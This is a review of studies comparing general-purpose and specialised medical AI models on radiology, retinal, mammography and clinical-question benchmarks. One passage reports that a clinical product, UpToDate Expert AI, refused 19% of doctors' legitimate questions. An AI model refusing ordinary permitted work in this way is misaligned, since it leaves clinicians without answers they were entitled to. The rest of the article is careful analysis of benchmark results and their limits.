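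Claude Sonnet 5 judged the open answers in the full-context evaluation, which could have favoured other Claude models such as Opus 5.5. Anthropic also provided some of the project's computing resources. But Opus 5.5 also beat GPT-6 Astra on all four closed tasks, which are scored without a judge. Astra did better than Opus 5.5 at open detection, scoring 0.296 against 0.243. On closed whole-image questions, Astra scored 0.469, about the same as Qwen3.8-27B, so the ranking of general-purpose models depends heavily on the task.

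The team published 3,162 of its hardest open questions with answers and kept 9,303 private. Opus 5.5 led on both sets, scoring 0.370 on the public questions and 0.336 on the private ones. All nine models tested did worse on the private questions. The two sets come from partly different sources and may not be equally hard, so the lower scores do not prove that the models had memorised public questions.

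### What medical training added on MMBU

The main comparison includes several medical models with their base models. The table gives their scores on closed questions.

| Base model → medical model | Whole image: base | Whole image: medical | Outlined region: base | Outlined region: medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B → LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.254 | 0.157 | 0.331 | 0.250 |
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 4B | 0.296 | 0.317 | 0.323 | 0.402 |
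| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.296 | 0.278 | 0.323 | 0.322 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Lingshu-7B | 0.249 | 0.150 | 0.289 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B → Lingshu-32B | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → OctoMed-7B | 0.249 | 0.351 | 0.289 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B → OctoMed-2-8B | 0.321 | 0.342 | 0.291 | 0.263 |

Only MedGemma 4B and Lingshu-32B improved in both columns. MedGemma 1.5, the newer version, lost its predecessor's advantage. Both OctoMed models improved on whole images but got worse on outlined regions.

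The two OctoMed models also show how quickly general-purpose models can catch up. On whole images, OctoMed-7B scored 0.102 higher than its base model. Qwen3-VL-8B, from the next generation of the same general-purpose family, scored 0.072 higher than that base model, so it made up most of the difference without OctoMed's medical training. OctoMed-2-8B scored only 0.021 higher than Qwen3-VL-8B, which is within the margins of error.

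*MMBU* also compared six of these pairs question by question on closed classification, leaving out OctoMed-2. A medical model wins a question if it is right and its base model is wrong. MedGemma 4B won 18.7% of the questions and lost 13.4%, OctoMed-7B won 15.5% and lost 9.9%, and Lingshu-32B won 13.8% and lost 12.4%. Most questions were ties. About half of the medical models beat their base model overall. These percentages are not comparable with Jeong and colleagues' win rates, which count whole tests rather than single questions.

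A hospital that replaced Gemma with MedGemma would therefore get more right answers, but also some mistakes on images that Gemma had read correctly.

All the medical models tested beat their base models on the older benchmarks VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. On the corresponding parts of MMBU, OctoMed still improved on its base model, but MedGemma performed about the same as its base model and the Lingshu models did worse than theirs. One possible reason is that developers often train medical VLMs on the training portions of the older benchmarks. MMBU's questions also differ from the older ones in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the lost advantage comes from familiar training material.

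Models with more medical training data tended to win more questions. The amount of data accounts for 41% of the variation in win rates (R² = 0.41, a correlation of about 0.64), but this is weak evidence with so few models. If the calculation used the six pairs, a correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance about one time in six. The models also differ in size, architecture and training method. The win rate doesn't count losses, so a model that changed more of its answers in both directions could have a higher win rate without being any better.

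### Other recent image studies

In several smaller studies from 2026, whether medical VLMs or general-purpose models performed better depended on the task and on how the researchers measured success.

*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) tests whether models hallucinate, meaning that they make claims the image does not support. On every type of image, LLaVA-1.5 beat LLaVA-Med, and the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beat MedGemma of the same size. Medical training may not explain the second result, because Qwen3-VL is not MedGemma's base model.

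*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) reports more mixed results on real cases. On 679 radiology cases, Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro clearly outperformed MedGemma 27B, with 56.0% correct against 43.0%, but MedGemma did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 40.8%. MedGemma was ahead of Gemini on the 98 neurology cases, 70.4% to 65.3%. With so few cases, Gemini's confidence interval ran from 56.1% to 74.5%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

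On *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), a benchmark on the gap between explanations for experts and for lay readers, MedGemma 27B scored 67.2 overall, above Claude Opus 4.7 (64.1) and GPT-5.5 (60.6) but below Gemini 2.5 Flash (70.6). MedGemma 4B scored only 47.8, so one MedGemma model's result can be a very poor guide to another's.

A model can also rank images well but classify them badly. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) asked five models to grade how badly movement had affected MRI scans. MedGemma 1.5 4B ranked the scans best, with an AUC of 0.821, while the other models scored between 0.589 and 0.709. But when it had to choose a grade, it called 92.7% of the scans "severe". AUC measures only the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether the cut-off is badly placed. A hospital could correct the cut-off using its own labelled scans, but without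 that correction, MedGemma's better ranking would be of little use.

*Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared the latest general-purpose models with models fine-tuned to check whether medical images line up correctly. It found that the fine-tuned models matched or beat the general-purpose ones on this task but did worse on others.

Test settings can also favour one side. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the radiology model's developers ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per answer, but allowed their own model 300 and MedGemma 500. The 100-token limit may not matter for a yes-or-no question, but it could cut off a longer answer. This test does not show what the general-purpose models can do with their usual settings.

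### A text-only test of clinical products

The best-known comparison of general-purpose and specialised medical AI did not involve images. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that answer doctors' questions. Both use a language model that draws on medical literature found by a search system. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version with newer models on 12 June 2026.

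The study compared products whose makers do not disclose which language models they use or how they trained them. The products may run on general-purpose models, so the study can't show whether medical training helps or harms.

The revised study used 500 MedQA questions, which are written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 health prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with physician-written criteria for a good answer. It also used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked the system's internal version of GPT. The table combines the MedQA and HealthBench scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* with the clinicians' ratings from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

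| System | MedQA (% right) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general-purpose models led in all three parts, but some gaps were small. On MedQA, Claude answered three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, well within the margin of error. The HealthBench gaps were much larger. On the real questions, the two paid or specialist products did no better than the AI summaries above Google's search results.

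Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the real questions without knowing which system had written them. Each answer was rated by three of them for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. They often disagreed about individual answers, though most disagreements were by a single point. Agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their overall rankings of the systems were much more consistent, and all 12 put the general-purpose models above the clinical tools.

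OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, at an average of 2.84, but that can't account for its whole deficit. If the overall score is a simple average of the four ratings, raising its clarity rating to 3.52, Claude's overall score, would lift OpenEvidence's overall score only from 3.24 to 3.41. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1 to 3% for the general-purpose models and OpenEvidence. A refusal may be the safest reply to some questions, but it leaves the doctor without an answer.

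The systems did not differ significantly in how often clinicians flagged an answer as harmful or invented. However, among the clinicians' comments on poor answers, Vishwanath and colleagues found 12 about missing safety-critical information in OpenEvidence's answers, compared with four each for GPT-5.2 and Claude and two for Gemini. These numbers are only a rough guide, because comments were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards.

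### The reviewers' objections

The first version of the study used only MedQA and HealthBench, not the real questions, and one reviewer thought its flaws undermined its conclusions. According to the *Peer Review File*, the reviewer mainly objected that the evaluation was circular, because OpenAI had made HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest. The general-purpose models might also have been trained on the public test questions. A second reviewer pointed out that developers update these models more often, which makes it more likely that their training data includes a public benchmark.

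Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the real questions, which had never been public, and the blinded ratings. They also replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models the study was testing. The first reviewer found this better but still circular, and argued that the clinicians' ratings should be the main evidence. The researchers agreed and now describe HealthBench as supplementary.

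The reviewer also objected that the two groups of systems had been tested under different conditions. The researchers sent questions to the general-purpose models through programming interfaces, with search switched on, but typed them into the clinical tools' websites because, they said, those tools offered no other access. The reviewer then suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The researchers refused, arguing that both affect how useful an answer is to a doctor. That is reasonable for comparing products as doctors use them, but it means the ratings don't measure medical knowledge alone.

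The researchers tested all the general-purpose models in February 2026, but they had collected at least some of the clinical tools' answers to MedQA and HealthBench between September and November 2025. They tested every system on the real questions in February, which is another reason to give those questions more weight.

### The vendors' response

OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the study, alleging "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). The company says the researchers had asked for access to its system to power an in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. Publicly available information is not enough to determine whether the allegation is true.

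UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the study and that it had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. The first objection is partly fair, since the researchers released their rating criteria and sample questions but not all 100 questions. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, still found the real questions the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that such ratings favour general-purpose models because those models write more fluently.

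OpenEvidence also criticized the benchmarks. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes its complaint that HealthBench scored one of OpenEvidence's answers 20% lower for lacking a particular email header. If so, part of the large HealthBench gap reflects style. But Kucharski points out that the year before, OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam.

### A second study with the opposite result

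A larger survey of doctors soon favoured OpenEvidence. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which systems had written them. The main test used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, and the physicians judged questions from their own specialty. The researchers calculated a win difference for each system:

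win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

OpenEvidence led on accuracy, with a win difference of 24.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, at −1.5% and −2.1%, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1%. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

GPT-5.5's short answers may have hurt its results. Its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length does not explain its lead over them.

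OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.8% responded, and about half of those who finished already had OpenEvidence accounts. The lead was smaller among physicians without an account.

The studies may disagree largely because of where their questions came from. General-purpose models did better on the NYU questions, which came from doctors who had chosen to ask GPT, while OpenEvidence did better in the second study, where the doctors had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may use the two tools for different purposes. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model.

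But the questions can't be the only reason, because OpenEvidence also won when the physicians compared answers to HealthBench questions, with a win difference of 14.1% for accuracy. In the NYU study, it had scored far below all three general-purpose models on HealthBench. The second study used newer versions of most of the systems. Its physicians also chose between two answers, whereas in the NYU study an AI panel checked each answer against a list of criteria. Either change could have affected the result.

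These systems' exam scores are now too close to show which is better. TechTarget reports that a later OpenEvidence model answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly, while Claude Fable 5 missed two (99.7%), Gemini 3.7 Flash missed five (99.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol missed six (99.1%).

Harder text-only tests still show differences between systems, and no system leads on all of them. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), OpenEvidence had the highest clinical reasoning score of ten models, 0.718 against an average of 0.543. Baichuan-M4 led on evidence-based decisions with 0.459, but came last at recommending what to do for a patient, with 0.082. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score for recommendations, at only 0.246.

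## Which tasks do specialised medical models still do better?

Specialised models still do better on many narrow, well-defined tasks, such as detecting diabetic eye disease, finding bleeding in the brain and screening mammograms. Medical VLMs tend to beat general-purpose ones on the types of image they were trained on, but this lead often disappears once someone fine-tunes the general-purpose model for the task. Some of the largest published gaps come from tests of models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models.

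### Familiar and unfamiliar types of image

Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?* whether a general-purpose model could catch up with a medical one after a little fine-tuning. They later expanded the study into MedVLMBench, which covers 18 models and 12 datasets. Contrastive models such as CLIP and MedSigLIP diagnose disease from six image datasets, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, retinas and tissue samples. Generative models such as LLaVA and MedGemma answer closed questions from six visual question answering datasets.

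The researchers used linear probing and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to some of the model's matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A matrix W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. The first version of the study used a rank of eight. At that rank, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so training adjusts only 16,000 numbers.

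The table shows the estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. An image type counts as familiar if the medical model's training data included it.

| Comparison | Diagnosis (AUC) | VQA (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images, neither model tuned | Medical by 4 (−3 to 11) | Medical by 7 (1 to 12) |
| Familiar images, only the general-purpose model tuned | General-purpose by 18 (5 to 31) | General-purpose by 9 (3 to 14) |
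| Unfamiliar images, both tuned | General-purpose by 5 (−1 to 11) | General-purpose by 6 (0 to 11) |

In diagnosis, chance could explain both the medical models' lead on familiar images and the general-purpose models' lead on unfamiliar ones. The VQA results are stronger evidence, although the last interval only just reaches zero.

The middle row would matter most to a hospital choosing between a ready-made medical model and tuning a general-purpose one, but it is not a fair test of medical training because only the general-purpose models got the extra tuning. The first version of the study has scores for both sides after LoRA tuning on familiar images, and the results were mixed. On CheXpert chest X-rays, MedCLIP had an AUC of 90.4 and CLIP 85.7, but MedCLIP's training data had included CheXpert. On tissue samples, CLIP and PLIP, a pathology model, both reached 99.9. LLaVA-Med beat LLaVA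 by 7.6 points on the closed questions of VQA-RAD, which is about the margin of error, and the two were within a point of each other on SLAKE and PathVQA.

"Light" tuning saves computing power, but it can still need a lot of labelled data. Zhong and colleagues list 223,414 training images for CheXpert and only 364 for PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs. They did not measure how few labels a general-purpose model needs to match a medical one. On PAPILA, the tuned general-purpose models averaged 77.9 and the best untuned medical model scored 75.9, but with only 56 test images, that difference means very little.

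There is some evidence that narrow medical training carries over to new types of image. In *Worse than Random?*, Yan, He and colleagues (2025) found that CheXagent, a model trained only on chest X-rays, could apply some of what it had learned to other kinds of chest scan. Overall, though, CheXagent scored 30.6% and GPT-4o scored 55.6% on the test, which gave credit only if a model both confirmed a real feature of the image and rejected an invented one.

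### Diabetic eye disease

High blood sugar can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell affected eyes from healthy ones. It used 516 photographs from IDRiD, an Indian dataset, and 348 of them showed the disease. It then tested the same models on a second dataset, DeepDRiD.

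The conversational models in the table answered without examples. The other models are image encoders, which the researchers trained on IDRiD by linear probing or by fine-tuning their last two blocks of layers. RETFound and EyeCLIP are specialised eye models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | IDRiD accuracy | IDRiD sensitivity | IDRiD specificity | DeepDRiD sensitivity | DeepDRiD specificity |
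|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Zero-shot | 77.9 | 67.4 | 99.6 | 45.6 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Zero-shot | 88.5 | 84.8 | 96.4 | 73.2 | 74.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Zero-shot | 88.2 | 92.6 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| RETFound | Fine-tuned | 77.1 | 75.3 | 80.9 | 98.4 | 0.8 |
| RETFound | Linear probe | 86.8 | 91.9 | 76.2 | 42.4 | 93.0 |
| EyeCLIP | Fine-tuned | 85.8 | 81.3 | 95.2 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
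| EyeCLIP | Linear probe | 88.2 | 91.4 | 81.6 | 21.1 | 97.9 |
| MedSigLIP | Fine-tuned | 94.8 | 93.1 | 98.2 | 81.6 | 78.4 |
| MedSigLIP | Linear probe | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.8 | 81.9 | 85.9 |

On IDRiD, Gemini matched or beat both eye models without any training on the dataset, but MedSigLIP clearly did best. Gemini and MedGemma had almost the same accuracy, but Gemini missed about 53 of the 348 affected eyes and raised six false alarms, while MedGemma missed about 26 and raised about 35 false alarms. MedGemma's errors may be preferable for screening, where a missed case can mean that someone loses their sight.

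MedGemma's advantage was clearer on DeepDRiD, where it beat Gemini on both sensitivity and specificity. GPT-5.2's accuracy there was 61.0%, lower than the 67.4% it would have scored by calling every eye diseased. Showing the models five labelled examples raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on DeepDRiD to 67.6% but lowered MedGemma's from 81.2% to 74.8%.

With linear probing, which keeps the model's parameters frozen, MedSigLIP scored about the same as after fine-tuning. Its original vectors therefore already separated healthy and diseased eyes well. Probing has far fewer parameters to learn than fine-tuning, which helps when there are only about 464 training images. RETFound gained 9.7 points from probing on IDRiD.

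However, a probe can fail on new images. EyeCLIP's probe found only 21.1% of affected eyes in DeepDRiD. Its AUC was 77.1, which means it still ranked the images fairly well, so much of the problem was a badly placed cut-off.

MedSigLIP's lead over the eye models may come partly from higher image resolution as well as its medical training. It received images at 448 by 448 pixels, while the other encoders received them at 224 by 224, and early signs of the disease can be tiny. MedSigLIP's lead over Gemini is partly due to training on IDRiD, but MedGemma was not trained on IDRiD in this study and still did better than Gemini on the second dataset.

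### A model with a specialist's curriculum

*Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis* (Holland, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) introduces RetinaVLM, a VLM built for one disease, age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. The model reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina's layers in cross-section.

Its training had two parts. For the first, the researchers used basic clinical records of 41,926 scans to generate 408,545 questions and answers, mostly about visible signs of disease. For the second, two ophthalmologists wrote detailed reports on 330 scans, and a language model turned these into 71,165 questions about subtler signs, disease stages and referral.

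The models then had to assign 276 new scans to one of six stages. RetinaVLM scored an F1 of 0.33 after the first part and 0.63 after the second. GPT-4o scored 0.29, and LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo scored lower. Junior ophthalmologists scored 0.78. Without knowing who had written each report, senior ophthalmologists judged 18 of RetinaVLM's 28 reports correct, compared with four of GPT-4o's and 25 of the junior doctors'.

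Training on 330 carefully described scans nearly doubled the score. Some of the gain probably came from learning the test's categories, because the other VLMs and the half-trained RetinaVLM often failed to name any of the six stages. The fully trained RetinaVLM was only about as good as GPT-4o overall at detecting ten individual signs of disease.

RetinaVLM was also useful for referral. Of 95 patients sent to a hospital for urgent treatment, only 29 needed it. RetinaVLM identified 23 of them and wrongly marked 17 others as urgent. Junior ophthalmologists identified 20 and wrongly marked two others.

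All the scans came from one hospital and one make of scanner, which probably helped RetinaVLM. It was also compared with older models, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. The study is good evidence that expert-written training material works, but not that a current general-purpose model would do as badly as GPT-4o.

### Matching images to captions

The most lopsided result in favour of medical training comes from image retrieval. *MedLayBench-V* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive models on 9,927 radiology images and their captions. For each image, a model ranked all the captions by how well they fitted. Recall@1 is the share of images for which the right caption came first, and recall@10 is the share for which it was in the top ten.

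| Model | Type | Recall@1 (%) | Recall@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | General-purpose | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| OpenCLIP-Huge | General-purpose | 3.3 | 12.6 |
| PubMedCLIP | Medical | 4.6 | 20.9 |
| PMC-CLIP | Medical | 29.0 | 64.1 |
| BiomedCLIP | Medical | 31.1 | 70.3 |

BiomedCLIP did almost as well (30.7%) when the captions were in plain language, so its lead doesn't depend on recognising jargon. Contamination may explain part of the lead, because the test captions and BiomedCLIP's 15 million training pairs both come from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. But training on material from that archive can't be enough by itself, because PubMedCLIP also learned from PubMed Central images and did little better than OpenCLIP.

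A hospital that wants to search an archive for similar cases should therefore consider a medical encoder. The result is weaker evidence about diagnosis, because matching a caption can depend as much on the body part or type of scan as on the disease. CLIP dates from 2021.

### Fractures and chest X-rays

*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) compared a single-task model with general-purpose models on wrist X-rays of 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. The researchers had trained the single-task model, a convolutional neural network (CNN, an older type of image model), on other patients from the same dataset.

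| Model | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 74.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 14.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.2 | 69.0 |

GPT-4o found the most fractures only because it reported one in almost every child. All three general-purpose models performed close to chance. They date from 2024, however, and newer ones seem much better. In *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, which tested models on fractures near the wrist, sensitivity was 99.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 93.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 72.0% for ChatGPT 5.3. High sensitivity is only impressive if specificity is high too. Progress also varies by bone and by model. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that GPT-5 Pro detected 64.3% of hand fractures and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 33.8%. All 65 patients in that study had a fracture, so it could not measure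 false alarms.

On chest X-rays, some general-purpose models can now rank images by how likely they are to show a finding nearly as well as a single-task model can, but they set poor cut-offs for calling the finding present. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose models on an enlarged heart, pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion. GPT-5.4's AUCs for these findings were 0.859, 0.836 and 0.883. CheXNeXt, a dedicated chest X-ray classifier, had earlier scored 0.831, 0.924 and 0.901, but on a different dataset, so the comparison is only rough.

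Despite its good AUC, GPT-5.4 detected only 4.3% of the cases of pulmonary oedema. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 97.3% but correctly cleared only 24.1% of the patients without it. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 87.6% and correctly cleared 46.1%. None of the three models would be acceptable as a stand-alone detector.

### Brain scans

Dedicated software for detecting brain haemorrhage has long been tested. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) combined 51 studies of such algorithms, some of them cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Pooled sensitivity was 94.5% and pooled specificity was 95.3%.

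General-purpose models have improved but still seem to be behind the dedicated algorithms. In *Where Are We Now?*, an early comparison, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 61.0% and a specificity of 57.5%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had 84.5% and 40.0%. A later study, *Diagnostic Role of ChatGPT in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, measured a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 84.8% for ChatGPT. If these figures held in a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 scans showed a bleed, ChatGPT would miss about 10 bleeds and raise about 137 false alarms per 1,000 scans, while the dedicated algorithms would miss five or six and raise about 42. But the studies used different scans, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

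General-purpose models do better on some other brain scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports that GPT-5 recognised all 110 strokes on diffusion-weighted MRI, a type of scan on which fresh strokes usually appear bright. It also wrongly identified strokes in 18 of the 110 control patients, for a specificity of 83.6%. In some of these cases, it mistook harmless bright areas for a stroke.

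### Mammography

The difference is clearest in breast cancer screening. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (Alarifi, Aloufi and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from 100 women who later had a biopsy. ChatGPT had a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 10.3%, while the radiologists' original reports had 82.0% and 56.4%.

ChatGPT's higher sensitivity is unimpressive because it flagged 93 of the 100 examinations. It also named the correct breast in only 37 of the 61 women with cancer, which is not reliably better than chance. The radiologists' specificity is also unusually low, because the study included only women whose doctors had been worried enough to order a biopsy.

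Dedicated systems have much stronger evidence from ordinary screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%. These sensitivities look low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough for cancers to appear between screenings. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a UK study of another dedicated system, the main workflow using the AI found 10.4% more cancers than two human readers without recalling more women.

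### Outlines and measurements

General-purpose VLMs are particularly weak at locating findings in an image. In the wrist study, the average overlap (IoU) between the models' boxes and the true fracture sites was below 0.1, and newer models also did poorly at detection on MMBU. Outlining a lesion is harder because the model must classify every pixel. Holland and colleagues recommend dedicated software for outlining, even though their own model can highlight the regions that influenced its reports.

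The image format can also prevent measurement. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* notes that the JPEG images given to GPT-5 did not include pixel size or slice thickness. No model could calculate the volume of a bleed without this information, which is available to software that reads the original scan files.

### What closes the gap

A small set of labelled local images is often the simplest remedy. GPT-5.4 ranks chest X-rays well but almost never reports pulmonary oedema. For a model like this, the labels may be enough to correct the cut-off, as with MedGemma's grading of MRI scans. This only works if the model's confidence scores are informative, and in the wrist study they weren't. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. If the images are the problem, the hospital can fine-tune the model or train a linear probe.

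Another option is to look up similar cases. Mazor and Hope (2025), in *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models*, combined two general-purpose VLMs, Pixtral and Qwen2-VL, with a search system that finds similar images and their captions or reports. The VLM answers the question once for each retrieved case, and the system averages the results:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | patient's image, case k) × weight of case k

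Suppose the system retrieves two cases with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the VLM estimates the probability of cancer as 0.2 with the first case and 0.9 with the second, the final probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. Mazor and Hope also trained the search system to favour cases that led the VLM to the right answer.

Mazor and Hope used between 546 and 7,007 training images for each classification task. On breast ultrasound, Pixtral reached 82% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 90% with retrieval. The medical models scored between 72% and 93%, though Mazor and Hope took those figures from earlier papers. On skin lesions, Pixtral's accuracy rose from 75% to 80%, level with the best medical model. On children's chest X-rays, Pixtral beat the medical models, but its F1 was only 0.14.

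This approach still needs medical data, but it stores them in a searchable database rather than in the model's parameters. It could also help a hospital decide which images to send to a doctor. The VLMs were much less accurate on images for which different retrieved cases led to different answers, even when they answered without retrieval.

A general-purpose model can also call specialist tools, as in MedRAX, where a language model uses separate tools for reading chest X-rays. *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework* found that MedRAX detected lung nodules with an accuracy of 71.1%, the same as BiomedCLIP, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone scored 65.1%. The study used only 100 X-rays, so the difference between MedRAX and Claude could easily be due to chance. Having several copies of a model discuss a case seems less promising, since Zhong and colleagues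 found limited and inconsistent gains from two such systems.

### Choosing a model for a task

The evidence favours a single-task model when the question is always the same, the images are similar and there are many labelled examples, as in breast screening. A single-task model is also the safest choice for drawing outlines and taking measurements. A medical VLM makes most sense when a hospital wants to ask varied questions about a common type of image and cannot tune a model itself. MedGemma's results on retinal photographs illustrate this, but a hospital would still have to test the particular model on its own images.

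A general-purpose model is a better starting point for types of image that medical models have rarely seen, if the hospital has labelled images and staff to tune and test it. The choice is harder without them, because the strongest general-purpose models are easy to try on a new task, but two of them can make opposite errors on the same images, as they did on the chest X-rays.

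## Why might broad training beat medical training?

General-purpose models probably outperform medical ones for several reasons. The best-supported reasons are that stronger language models help with questions that need reasoning, that further training can damage skills a model already had, and that many medical VLMs started from base models that are now out of date. Poor training data also limit some medical models. It is harder to tell how much general-purpose models benefit from medical material in their training data, or from image features that carry over from ordinary photographs.

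Some of the evidence comes from controlled ablations, in which researchers change one part of the training and keep everything else the same. The rest is correlational. Larger models tend to score higher, for example, but they also tend to be newer and trained on more data, so size may not be the reason. Some models score higher for reasons that have little to do with training. Jeong and colleagues showed that a single fixed prompt can favour one model, and some questions can be answered without the image.

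### Larger models and better reasoning

An exam question might describe a patient's symptoms, show a CT scan and ask for the best treatment. The model has to recognise the problem on the scan, know the treatments and rule out the wrong ones. A larger language model may be better at the last two even if it interprets the scan no more accurately. If so, its lead should be large on exam questions and small on questions that only ask what an image shows.

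Comparing Google's general-purpose models Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B is a fairly good test, because they have the same type of image encoder and differ mainly in the size of the language model. The table gives their scores from the *MedGemma Technical Report*, along with those of the small medical model. The chest X-ray scores are F1 and the rest are accuracy.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 4B |
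|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, general exam questions | 48.8 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| VQA-RAD, closed questions | 48.7 | 59.4 | 69.1 |
| Skin conditions | 52.5 | 66.9 | 71.8 |
| Tissue samples | 37.1 | 42.2 | 69.8 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 14.4 | 20.3 | 64.9 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 32.6 | 26.2 | 48.1 |

The larger Gemma scored 16 points higher on MMMU and 6 points lower on chest X-rays, as the explanation predicts. Its 14-point gain on skin conditions fits the explanation less well. MedGemma 4B beat the larger Gemma on all five medical tests, so a bigger language model was no substitute for training on the right kind of image.

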